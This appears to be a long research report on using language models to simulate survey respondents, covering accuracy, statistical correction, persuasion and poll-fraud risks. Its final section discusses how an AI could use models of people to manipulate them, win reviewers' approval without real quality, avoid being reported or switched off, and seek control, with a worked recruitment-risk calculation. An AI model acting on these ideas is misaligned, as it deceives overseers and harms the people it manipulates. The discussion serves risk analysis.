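| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
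| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Chance variation in the human data | 0.125 | – |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model matched the real distributions no better than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning cut its distance from them by 26% and closed about two-thirds of the gap to the level that chance alone produces.

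Fine-tuning also seems to correct under-dispersion, at least here. The real answers had an SD of 0.192, compared with 0.195 for the other fine-tuned model and only 0.154 for GPT-4o. The wider spread is probably why individual accuracy fell, since that measure favors answers near the middle of the scale. A different training method, which taught the model to tell one person's answer from another's, raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181.

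The gains were much larger when the model had already seen part of an experiment. Training a Llama model on three-quarters of the conditions reduced its distance on the remaining quarter from 0.219 to 0.063. This doesn't show that the model can predict treatment effects, because the score compares distributions within each condition, not the differences between conditions. Most treatments change answers only a little, so a model could score well by repeating the answers it had seen under the other conditions.

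SocSci210 contains only American respondents and closed questions. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-simulated demographic groups by only about a tenth.

Fine-tuning should also be compared with simpler ways of using the same data. For the two vaccination trials, Batistoni and colleagues fitted ordinary logistic regressions to the data they had used to train their language models. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, with no clear difference in the rest. More human data didn't always help. Models trained only on the Swedish pilot predicted individual decisions moderately well, but models trained on related studies before the pilot could barely predict them.

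### How rectification works

Generating more answers does not reduce a simulation's bias, and it makes the usual margin of error misleading. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* calculates an example in which 45% of people support something but a model puts support at 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval from 100 simulated answers contains the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong number.

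Rectification measures the model's error and subtracts it. Researchers interview a small random sample and have the model simulate the same people. They calculate the average gap between the real and simulated answers, then add it to the average of a much larger simulated sample:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ S + (1/n) × Σ (H − S)

S is a simulated answer and H is a human one. The first sum covers the N people who have only simulated answers, and the second covers the n people who were interviewed.

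Suppose 59% of 10,000 simulated people support a proposal. The researchers then interview 200 real people. Of these, 29% support it, while the model predicts 60% support among the same 200. The average gap is −31 points, so the corrected estimate is 28%.

This works however biased the model is. The formula adds the model's average for one sample and subtracts its average for the other, and *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out that both averages estimate the same population value. The bias therefore cancels, apart from chance differences between the two samples. Even if the model predicts yes for everybody, the estimate is 100% + (29% − 100%), or 29%, which is the result of the human survey.

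However, the human sample has to be sound. The proof in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* assumes that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection and that the sampled answers were not used to train the model. If supporters of the proposal are more willing to talk to pollsters, the human average will be too high, and so will the corrected estimate. Statistical adjustments can help, but they depend on assumptions about who responds.

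### How many interviews does it save?

The human sample already gives an unbiased estimate without any model, so the model is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. When N is very large, nearly all the remaining chance error comes from the interviews. Researchers can also multiply every simulated answer by a weight w, which gives:

variance = Var(H − wS) / n

The variance is smallest when w is the covariance of H and S divided by the variance of S. Substituting that weight leaves:

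variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(H) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The number of interviews needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so simulated answers can reduce that number by at most a fraction ρ².

| Correlation | Saving | Interviews needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

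The Columbia digital twins, whose correlation with real people averaged 0.20, belong in the first row. Here too, the correlation is across people, so a model that predicts which policies are popular but not who supports them doesn't reduce the amount of human data needed.

The saving is smaller when the number of profiles to simulate is limited. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives an example in which the correlation is 0.6 and the researchers have 100 interviews and the profiles of 900 other people. The saving is then 32% instead of 36%, which makes the 100 interviews worth about 148. Generating several answers for each of the 900 profiles does not make up for having too few profiles.

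A badly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise. If researchers use the simulated answers at full weight (w = 1) and those answers vary as much as real ones, the simulation helps only if its correlation with the real answers exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, it increases the variance by 60%. With the best weight, a useless model gets a weight of zero and does no harm. However, researchers have to estimate that weight from the same small sample, which adds some noise.

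### What rectification has achieved

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) combined rectification with several simulation methods. They estimated the average answers to three American survey questions about people's daily food intake, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the political neutrality of Supreme Court justices. The rectification used 100 human answers per question.

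| How the model simulated people | Average error before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Demographic personas | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Personas based on each person's past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

Most of this large improvement comes from the human answers. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied little on the model. The model improved precision by an average of about 1% to 7%, depending on the method. The largest gain on any question was 14%, for food intake. At full weight, the simulated answers reduced precision as much as losing 32% to 43% of the interviews would have.

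Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because the correction measures the model's errors, and a model makes no errors on answers it has memorized. The error was smallest when a fifth of the answers went to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on most of them gave slightly more precision but more than doubled the error, from about 1.2% to 3.0%.

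Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a group less accurate. In the food survey, the correction moved every simulated answer by the same amount. The error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Other tests found similarly modest gains. In an experiment by Broska and colleagues on moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues increased the effective sample size by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the 1,657 whose outcomes they used. By the formula, gains of this size imply correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.4. In the vaccination trial, a regression on four questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment.

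Most of the Swedish gain also disappeared when the researchers replaced each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no. For the models trained on the pilot, the average gain fell from 10% to 2%. An ordinary silicon sample, in which each persona gives one answer, therefore loses much of the information that rectification could use.

In Ghana, the simulations produced no detectable gain, but spreading the same number of participants over more villages could have increased precision as much as recruiting 2.7 times as many participants under the original design. People in the same village tended to make the same decision, so interviewing many of them added little.

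How interviews are divided among questions matters in surveys too. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tested rectification on the Twin-2K-500 data and on a large election survey. With equal numbers of interviews per question, rectification reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% on the first and 1.5% on the second. The 3.6% reduction is close to the 4% that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.2. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in the other.

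They then assigned more interviews to questions the model was likely to predict badly, judging by the results of earlier questions. The reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5%. Part of this gain may not require a language model, since statisticians have long recommended more interviews for questions on which people's answers vary more.

### Rebuilding a survey from 74 people

A researcher may want to recover the main patterns of a whole survey, not just one corrected average. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do this from a small pilot. In the original survey, 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The models received every participant's profile but the answers of only 74 participants, or 5%.

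The researchers calculated how well each person told true claims from false ones, then compared the real and simulated scores of the other 1,392 people. They checked whether the simulated scores had the same links to twelve traits, such as age and trust in intuition, as the real scores did, whether the two sets of scores had the same distribution, and whether the same individuals scored high in both.

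| Method | Agreement on the links (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions | Correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned to write the answer as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned to choose from fixed options | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on 74 people worked surprisingly well, but only in one of its two versions, and each result comes from a single training run. The prompt with one claim at a time did nearly as well on the links without using any pilot answers. The best model was much less accurate for the 215 conservatives. Its agreement on the links fell to 0.40 and its correlation for individuals fell to 0.17, though these estimates are uncertain because the group is small.

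Rectification helped only the worst simulations. People gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04 on a four-point scale. The estimate from the weakest prompt was 1.77, and rectification raised it to 2.12. But it also raised an almost perfect estimate from 2.02 to 2.11. All the prompted simulations ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because that was close to the average among the 74 people in the pilot. For the model fine-tuned to write its answers, rectification raised the estimate only from 1.57 to 1.58, because the model had trained on the pilot answers that were supposed to reveal its errors.

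### When is a correction necessary?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates exploratory uses of simulation from those meant to establish a fact about people. In an exploratory use, a researcher might simulate fifty versions of an experiment and run the most promising one on real people. A mistake in the simulation may waste that experiment, but it won't become a published finding. Exploration can still mislead researchers. In one large replication project, simulations produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

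Many researchers show that a model matched people in one study and then trust it in similar ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to justify a conclusion about human behavior. Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model wasn't trained on the studies in question and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying.

The condition on errors is hard to meet, because errors that cancel out in an average can still distort differences between groups. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could confirm the errors are harmless only by collecting the human answers the simulation was supposed to replace.

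A validation study should therefore test the quantity researchers intend to report. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues likewise recommend first checking the properties that matter for the intended use. Li and Ji found that realistic answers did not indicate accurate treatment effects. Researchers also need three separate sets of human answers: one for choosing a prompt or training a model, one for correcting the estimate, and one for testing the result.

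These requirements limit how much interviewing rectification can save. Each correction applies to one quantity, so a new question needs new interviews, a separate estimate for young women needs interviews with young women, and a treatment effect needs an experiment on real people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum number of people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have interviewed enough people to measure a model's errors reliably would be just as happy with those interviews alone. At a correlation of 0.35, a survey that would have needed 1,000 interviews still needs about 880, and the researchers must also write the questionnaire, recruit people and wait for their answers. Rectification is impossible for people whom nobody can interview, such as past generations, though some researchers propose simulating exactly those people.

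## Does the ability to simulate people help someone manipulate them?

A simulation could help a manipulator predict which of several messages will work best on a whole population, which requires predicting treatment effects accurately but no knowledge of any particular person. It could also help them tailor messages by predicting which argument will work on each individual. Experiments on both uses usually measure *persuasion*, which is any change in what people say they believe or intend to do. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. A model that can find the most effective honest message can probably find the most effective dishonest one too.

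### Choosing one message for everyone

Ashokkumar and colleagues showed that GPT-4 can predict the results of many survey experiments. According to Bickley, they also tested whether someone could misuse this ability to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. He warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages might still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

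Bickley wants safeguards to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing. That is difficult because a health agency deciding which rumor to rebut first would ask for the same ranking as a propagandist.

The value of a ranking depends on how accurate it is and how much the messages differ. Suppose the true effects of ten messages roughly follow a bell curve. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so that is how far the message with the highest predicted effect stands out among the predictions. But if predicted and true effects have a correlation of r, a message that is 1 SD above average in the predictions is only r SDs above average in reality. Compared with picking a message at random, the expected gain is therefore:

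gain = 1.54 × r × SD of the true effects

For 100 messages, 1.54 becomes 2.51. The table gives the gain in percentage points, assuming the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Best of 10 messages | Best of 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 predicts effects twice their real size. This error ruins a cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't hinder a propagandist who only wants to know which message to send, because doubling every prediction doesn't change how the messages rank.

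However, the correlation of 0.85 reported by Hewitt and colleagues is the wrong number for the formula, because it covers experiments on many topics. The correlation within a single campaign may be much lower, as it was in the megastudies.

Even a correlation of 0.2 would be useful, because small tests on real people aren't very accurate either. Suppose a campaign shows each of ten messages to a different group of 100 people, and about half of each group agrees with the message afterward. Each group's result has a standard error of 5 points from chance alone, much larger than the 1-point differences between the messages. The correlation between the test results and the true effects is then 1 / √(1² + 5²), or about 0.2. A model that ranked messages this well could replace those 1,000 interviews. Testing each message on 1,000 people would raise the real test's correlation to 0.53, and asking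 people's opinions both before and after they see the message can raise it further.

The model adds less for professional campaigners, who don't choose at random. If a strategist and a model each have a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects and make unrelated mistakes, averaging their rankings raises the correlation to about 0.28 and the gain from picking the top-ranked of ten options from 0.31 to 0.43 points. Someone who already posts a lot of propaganda can also see which posts people share, which is free evidence from real people.

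*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of this kind of selection. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In one part, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

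This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 percentage points, but raised it by only 0.6 for models already trained by companies such as OpenAI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. The formula also implies this, since the gain shrinks as the true effects become more alike. So a model of how people react does help someone persuade them, but this one had learned from tens of thousands of real reactions, and an ordinary persona prompt doesn't draw on such data.

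### Tailoring messages to individuals

Much of the fear of personalized propaganda comes from one experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic, such as school uniforms, for about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to persuade the participant.

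When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without the data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personalized GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive than plain GPT-4. They withdrew that claim in a September 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. Personalization raised the odds of persuasion by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment still shows that a chatbot with personal data can beat human debaters, but it no longer establishes that the data was the reason.

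The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear but tiny benefit. They personalized the chatbot in three ways: putting the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the prompt, training the chatbot on conversations labeled with personal data, and giving personal data to the model that chose between its replies. The last method is close to using a digital twin to pick the arguments that would persuade the person it simulates. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method increased it by more than 1 point in any experiment.

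Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Poland, after people talked to personalized chatbots for opposing candidates, their preferences differed by 9.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so each chatbot moved people by about 5 points. Removing the personalization reduced the difference by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence reduced it by 7.7 points.

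| Experiment | Participants | Estimated benefit of personalization | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | 49% higher odds | −3% to 128% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 0.43 points | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | 1.6 points | −2.9 to 6.0 |

These results are compatible, because the two smaller experiments could not have detected a benefit of half a point and can't rule out a larger one in the situations they tested. One result from Poland does favor personalization. The personalized chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski by 4.4 points, an effect that disappeared without personalization. But supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, showed no such pattern, so the result may be due to chance.

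Other studies disagree about whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untargeted messages from GPT-4. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or moral values changed attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

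### Why tailoring adds so little

Tailoring arguments helps only to the extent that people react to them differently, and people with very different opinions can still react to the same argument in much the same way. Suppose a manipulator has ten arguments, and each argument's effect on a person is its average effect plus a part specific to that person. If the specific parts have an SD of 2 points, and the model's predictions of them correlate at 0.2 with the true values, the formula gives a gain of 0.6 points over sending everyone an equally good general argument (1.54 × 0.2 × 2). These numbers are invented, but they show how a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured could arise.

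The correlation may well be lower than 0.2, because the Columbia digital twins reached that figure when predicting people's answers, and predicting what will change someone's answer is harder. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested a simpler task, predicting Serbian participants' reactions to social media posts. The agents scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that thousands of cheap agents with this accuracy could still be dangerous together, because their combined predictions may be useful even if each one is unreliable. That is plausible for choosing posts that will be popular overall, but it doesn't make the agents any better at choosing a post for one person.

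A message tailored to a wrong guess about someone can also do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a mismatched message loses as much as a matched one gains, compared with a generic message, tailoring works better overall only when the manipulator is right about more than half the audience. If it loses twice as much, the manipulator has to be right about more than two-thirds.

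### What makes chatbots persuasive

Manipulators may not need much personal data, because general-purpose persuasion already works. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a gain about five times as large as the gain from personalization. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

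*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, a chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate arguing for it. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect of the four models and Grok 4 the smallest.

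Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time rather than more skill. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions immediately afterward, so their result doesn't show whether the chatbot's effect or the video's lasts longer. They also found that the instruction to supply information did not help every model. It lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so there may be no single method of persuasion that works with all of them.

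Chatbots can also spread falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them.

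The same study also found limits on the harm. A later correction reversed the effect of the conspiracy arguments. People who had heard the case against a theory wrote noticeably more accurate practice social media posts, while those who had heard the case for it changed their posts little. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

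### Simulated voters in campaigns

Political campaigns already test messages on focus groups, small groups of voters who discuss a subject while a researcher listens. Simulated focus groups would be much cheaper. "Fake Plastic Voters" sets out when political parties could reasonably use them, according to its co-author Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas, 2026).

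Their answer depends on the purpose. Novelli opposes using a simulation to learn how people make sense of politics, since it can't reproduce the silences and embarrassment that are informative in a real group. A party can use one to help it decide what to do, but only after considering two things:

- **The cost of a mistake.** An internal brainstorming session carries almost no risk. A decision to enter an alliance with another party is hard to reverse, and Novelli thinks no party should base it on simulated voters.
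- **The quality of the simulation.** Asking a chatbot to invent a voter is the weakest method. Digital twins of real people may be the most accurate, but they raise the most legal problems. For most purposes, Novelli prefers a simulated population that matches the real one statistically without copying anyone.

He worries especially about outliers, people with unusual views who sometimes change the minds of those around them. Under-dispersion removes these people from the simulation, so a campaign that relied on it could miss the start of a shift in opinion.

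Allen Porter raises a related problem in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals. He imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model immediately gives a convincing answer, though "no voter actually gave it". A plausible answer can replace real research without anyone noticing, while an absurd one would do little damage because nobody would act on it.

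Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, told Karpas that simulated opinion could affect voters too. Politicians help decide which subjects the public talks about. If they rely on a model to tell them what the public thinks and repeat its answers in speeches, people may come to believe that others hold these views. This could mislead voters even if no politician intends to.

Weak predictions are more useful to manipulators than to honest campaigns, because manipulators can tolerate more errors. A party that adopts an unpopular policy because of a bad simulation may lose an election over it. An anonymous network that posts fifty messages loses almost nothing if forty of them fail, since the people running it don't have to answer for their mistakes.

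### Fake respondents in real polls

Someone can also use simulated people to corrupt opinion polls. The simulated answers only need to look plausible enough for the pollster to keep them, even if they don't match any actual population. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that an AI respondent he had built passed nearly all the standard checks for inattentive survey-takers.

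When opinion is closely divided, a small number of fake answers can change a poll's headline result. Suppose 510 of 1,000 real respondents prefer one candidate and 490 prefer the other. Adding 21 fake supporters of the second candidate, about 2% of the sample, reverses the result. Reversing a ten-point lead would take 101.

Questions about rare views are even easier to distort. If 1% of the public supports political violence and 3% of respondents are fakes who always say yes, the poll will show about 4% support. The Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on this threat says that respondents who answer carelessly for money also tend to say yes, and that open-enrollment polls have produced errors on rare views, including support for political violence.

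The severity of the threat depends on how a pollster finds respondents. In the Q&A, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on survey methods, distinguishes *opt-in* polls, which anyone can join online, from *probability* polls, in which the pollster selects people at random. Pew mails letters to addresses drawn from a list of nearly all American homes. Nobody can volunteer for the panel or open several accounts.

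Kennedy estimates that a fraudster with five automated accounts on opt-in sites, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's panel who let an AI answer would earn about $22. This is a good argument about fraud for profit, but someone who wants to change a published result would be willing to lose money. Random selection is the stronger protection against that person, because nobody can buy a place on the panel.

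Fake respondents would also undermine rectification. If some of the respondents in an opt-in sample are language models, the correction will treat their answers as the truth and may leave the simulation's errors in place.

### How AI companies treat the risk

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list capabilities that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the capabilities its framework tracks and left it to other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning with its products. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the rules for a model depend on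 the version in force at its release.

A threshold based on how well a chatbot argues would miss some of the uses Bickley describes, because a model that only ranks existing posts or fills in a survey is not used to persuade anyone directly. Testing for these uses would require measuring how well a model predicts treatment effects within a single campaign.

Frameworks for the most capable models also don't cover small ones. Llama 3.1 8B is a free model that can run on a laptop. When Hackenburg and colleagues had their trained model choose its replies, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the far larger GPT-4o. A company's refusals and accuracy instructions protect people only from manipulators who use that company's service.

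### Limits on mass manipulation

Laboratory effects don't translate directly into votes. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot had a somewhat larger effect, raising the stated probability of voting for Kamala Harris by 2.1 points or for Donald Trump by 1.4, depending on which candidate the chatbot supported. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

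An attempt to estimate the effect on an election has to multiply several small numbers. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot, the conversation shifts the vote by 2 points, and a third of the shift lasts until election day:

0.05 × 2 × 1/3 = 0.03 points

That is one vote in 3,000. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would make it one in 1,500. The number of people reached matters more here than persuasive skill, which also favors choosing one good message for everyone over tailoring messages to individuals. If choosing a better message makes an advertisement 0.3 points more effective, half of all voters see it, and a third of the effect lasts, the gain is 0.05 points. Either effect could decide only an extremely close race.

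The experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because they pay people to take part. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. If both sides use equally good tools, much of the effect should cancel out. But Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. People might be less resistant to a hidden attempt.

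The calculation also assumes that the manipulator has to attract an audience. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about someone gaining control of an AI system that people already rely on for political information. That person would start with millions of users, who would return for other reasons and hear the message repeatedly. Single-conversation experiments can't measure how much this repeated exposure would add.

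## Would simulating people give an AI system an advantage over them?

An AI system acting on its own could also use predictions of how people would react. If its aims conflicted with ours, people might refuse its requests, warn others or switch it off. If the system could foresee these reactions, it could choose plans that avoid them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such a system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Two of them, social manipulation and strategizing, depend heavily on predicting people. Social manipulation could help the AI gain supporters or escape human control, and strategizing would help it reach distant goals despite opposition. The other four are hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence.

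Bostrom meant these abilities to be relative to those of others, so how accurately an AI needs to predict people depends partly on how well people predict each other. In some areas, people do this poorly. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiment results were already as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

### Should AI systems avoid modeling people?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that work without any model of human preferences or behavior. One of their reasons is the risk of manipulation, since a system needs information about what people overlook and how they will respond in order to deceive them. They think a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that uses those models to manipulate people, and that a bug could be enough to turn one into the other.

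Their first argument, however, is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI can model the people checking it. Suppose engineers inspect an AI's design for a new city's transit network. If the AI models transport but not people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good, but if it also models what engineers approve of, the design may look good only because the AI optimized it for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

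This problem could arise with much less accuracy than an AI would need to manipulate a particular person. The AI only has to predict what a typical reviewer will approve of, and models are better at predicting averages than individuals. Instruction tuning also trains them directly on what raters like.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that the worst possible mistakes are worse if a system knows what people value. If a programmer accidentally reversed the goal of a system built to solve puzzles, it would fail to solve them, but the same mistake in a system built to satisfy human preferences would make it work against those preferences. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be capable of suffering.

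They recommend more research on safety methods that don't require human models, such as limiting a system's side effects, making it safe to interrupt, and confining it. They also expect an AI trained in computer-generated worlds to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video.

Those who propose avoiding human models take seriously the objection that helpful systems have to model people. A transit planner needs to know when people travel and how far they will walk. Someone who makes a vague request relies on the system to work out what they mean, and even a precise specification usually leaves out something they care about. Human supervision also teaches a system about its supervisors, because every correction reveals what they want. And if systems that model people perform better, developers who avoid human models will fall behind.

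Chatbot developers have already chosen to build systems that model people, by training them on human text. Avoiding such models is more realistic for narrow systems, such as one that proves theorems, but this might not protect people for long. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with strong research skills could use them to develop social skills.

### What would the AI have to predict?

Some plans depend on **the public's reaction**, such as whether people will accept an AI system in a new role. Models already forecast the results of polls and economics trials well enough to be useful for predicting such reactions, but those polls and trials mostly covered ordinary questions and interventions. No earlier polls cover how people react when they discover that an AI system has been working against them, so a model's forecast of that would be much less reliable.

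Other plans depend on **a particular person**, such as an official who has to approve something. Models are much less accurate here. Even the best digital twins get more than a quarter of a person's survey answers wrong, and predicting whether someone will change their mind is even harder.

A planner that needs one person's help, no matter whose, can make up for poor predictions by asking many people. Suppose 5% of people would agree to a request and 1% would report it. Asking 100 people gives a 99% chance that at least one agrees (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), but also a 63% chance that at least one reports it. If a weak model of individuals helps the planner choose people who are twice as likely to agree, the planner needs to ask only 49 people for the same chance of success, and the risk of a report falls to 39%. Even poor predictions about individuals are valuable here because each failed attempt risks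 a report.

The most demanding plans depend on a long exchange in which people and the AI respond to each other. The AI must then predict later answers as well as the first, and each later answer depends on what has happened before it. Negotiation games test this ability directly, while surveys and one-off experiments reveal little about it.

### Cicero, an AI that planned with a model of people

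In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. It is hard to win without allies, but promises aren't binding. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the game, negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. Meta trained it on records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

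The records were necessary because a program can't learn to cooperate with people just by playing against itself. In a two-player contest such as chess, self-play can produce a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Earlier researchers tried self-play on Diplomacy without messages. Their program was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, because its strategy didn't fit what potential human allies expected. A model of people is therefore most valuable to an AI that needs their cooperation.

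The simplest way to predict people is to train a model to imitate their moves. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that such imitators play worse than the people they copy, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy. Cicero instead assumed that people partly follow habit and partly pursue their own advantage:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

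- **π(a)** is the predicted probability that a player chooses action a.
- **τ(a)** is the probability of that action according to a model that imitates people, given the position on the board and the conversation so far.
- **u(a)** is the payoff the player can expect from the action, given what the others will probably do.
- **λ** sets the balance between the two. A large λ keeps the prediction close to human habit, and a small one favors the action with the highest payoff.

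The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an ally has promised not to attack. In similar situations, people keep the promise 90% of the time and break it 10% of the time. Keeping it would give the ally an expected 0.20 of the final score, and breaking it 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the calculation is:

keep: 0.9 × exp(0.20/0.1) = 6.65

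break: 0.1 × exp(0.25/0.1) = 1.22

The predicted chance of betrayal is 1.22 / (6.65 + 1.22), or 15%. Betrayal has a higher payoff, so it is more likely than it would be from habit alone.

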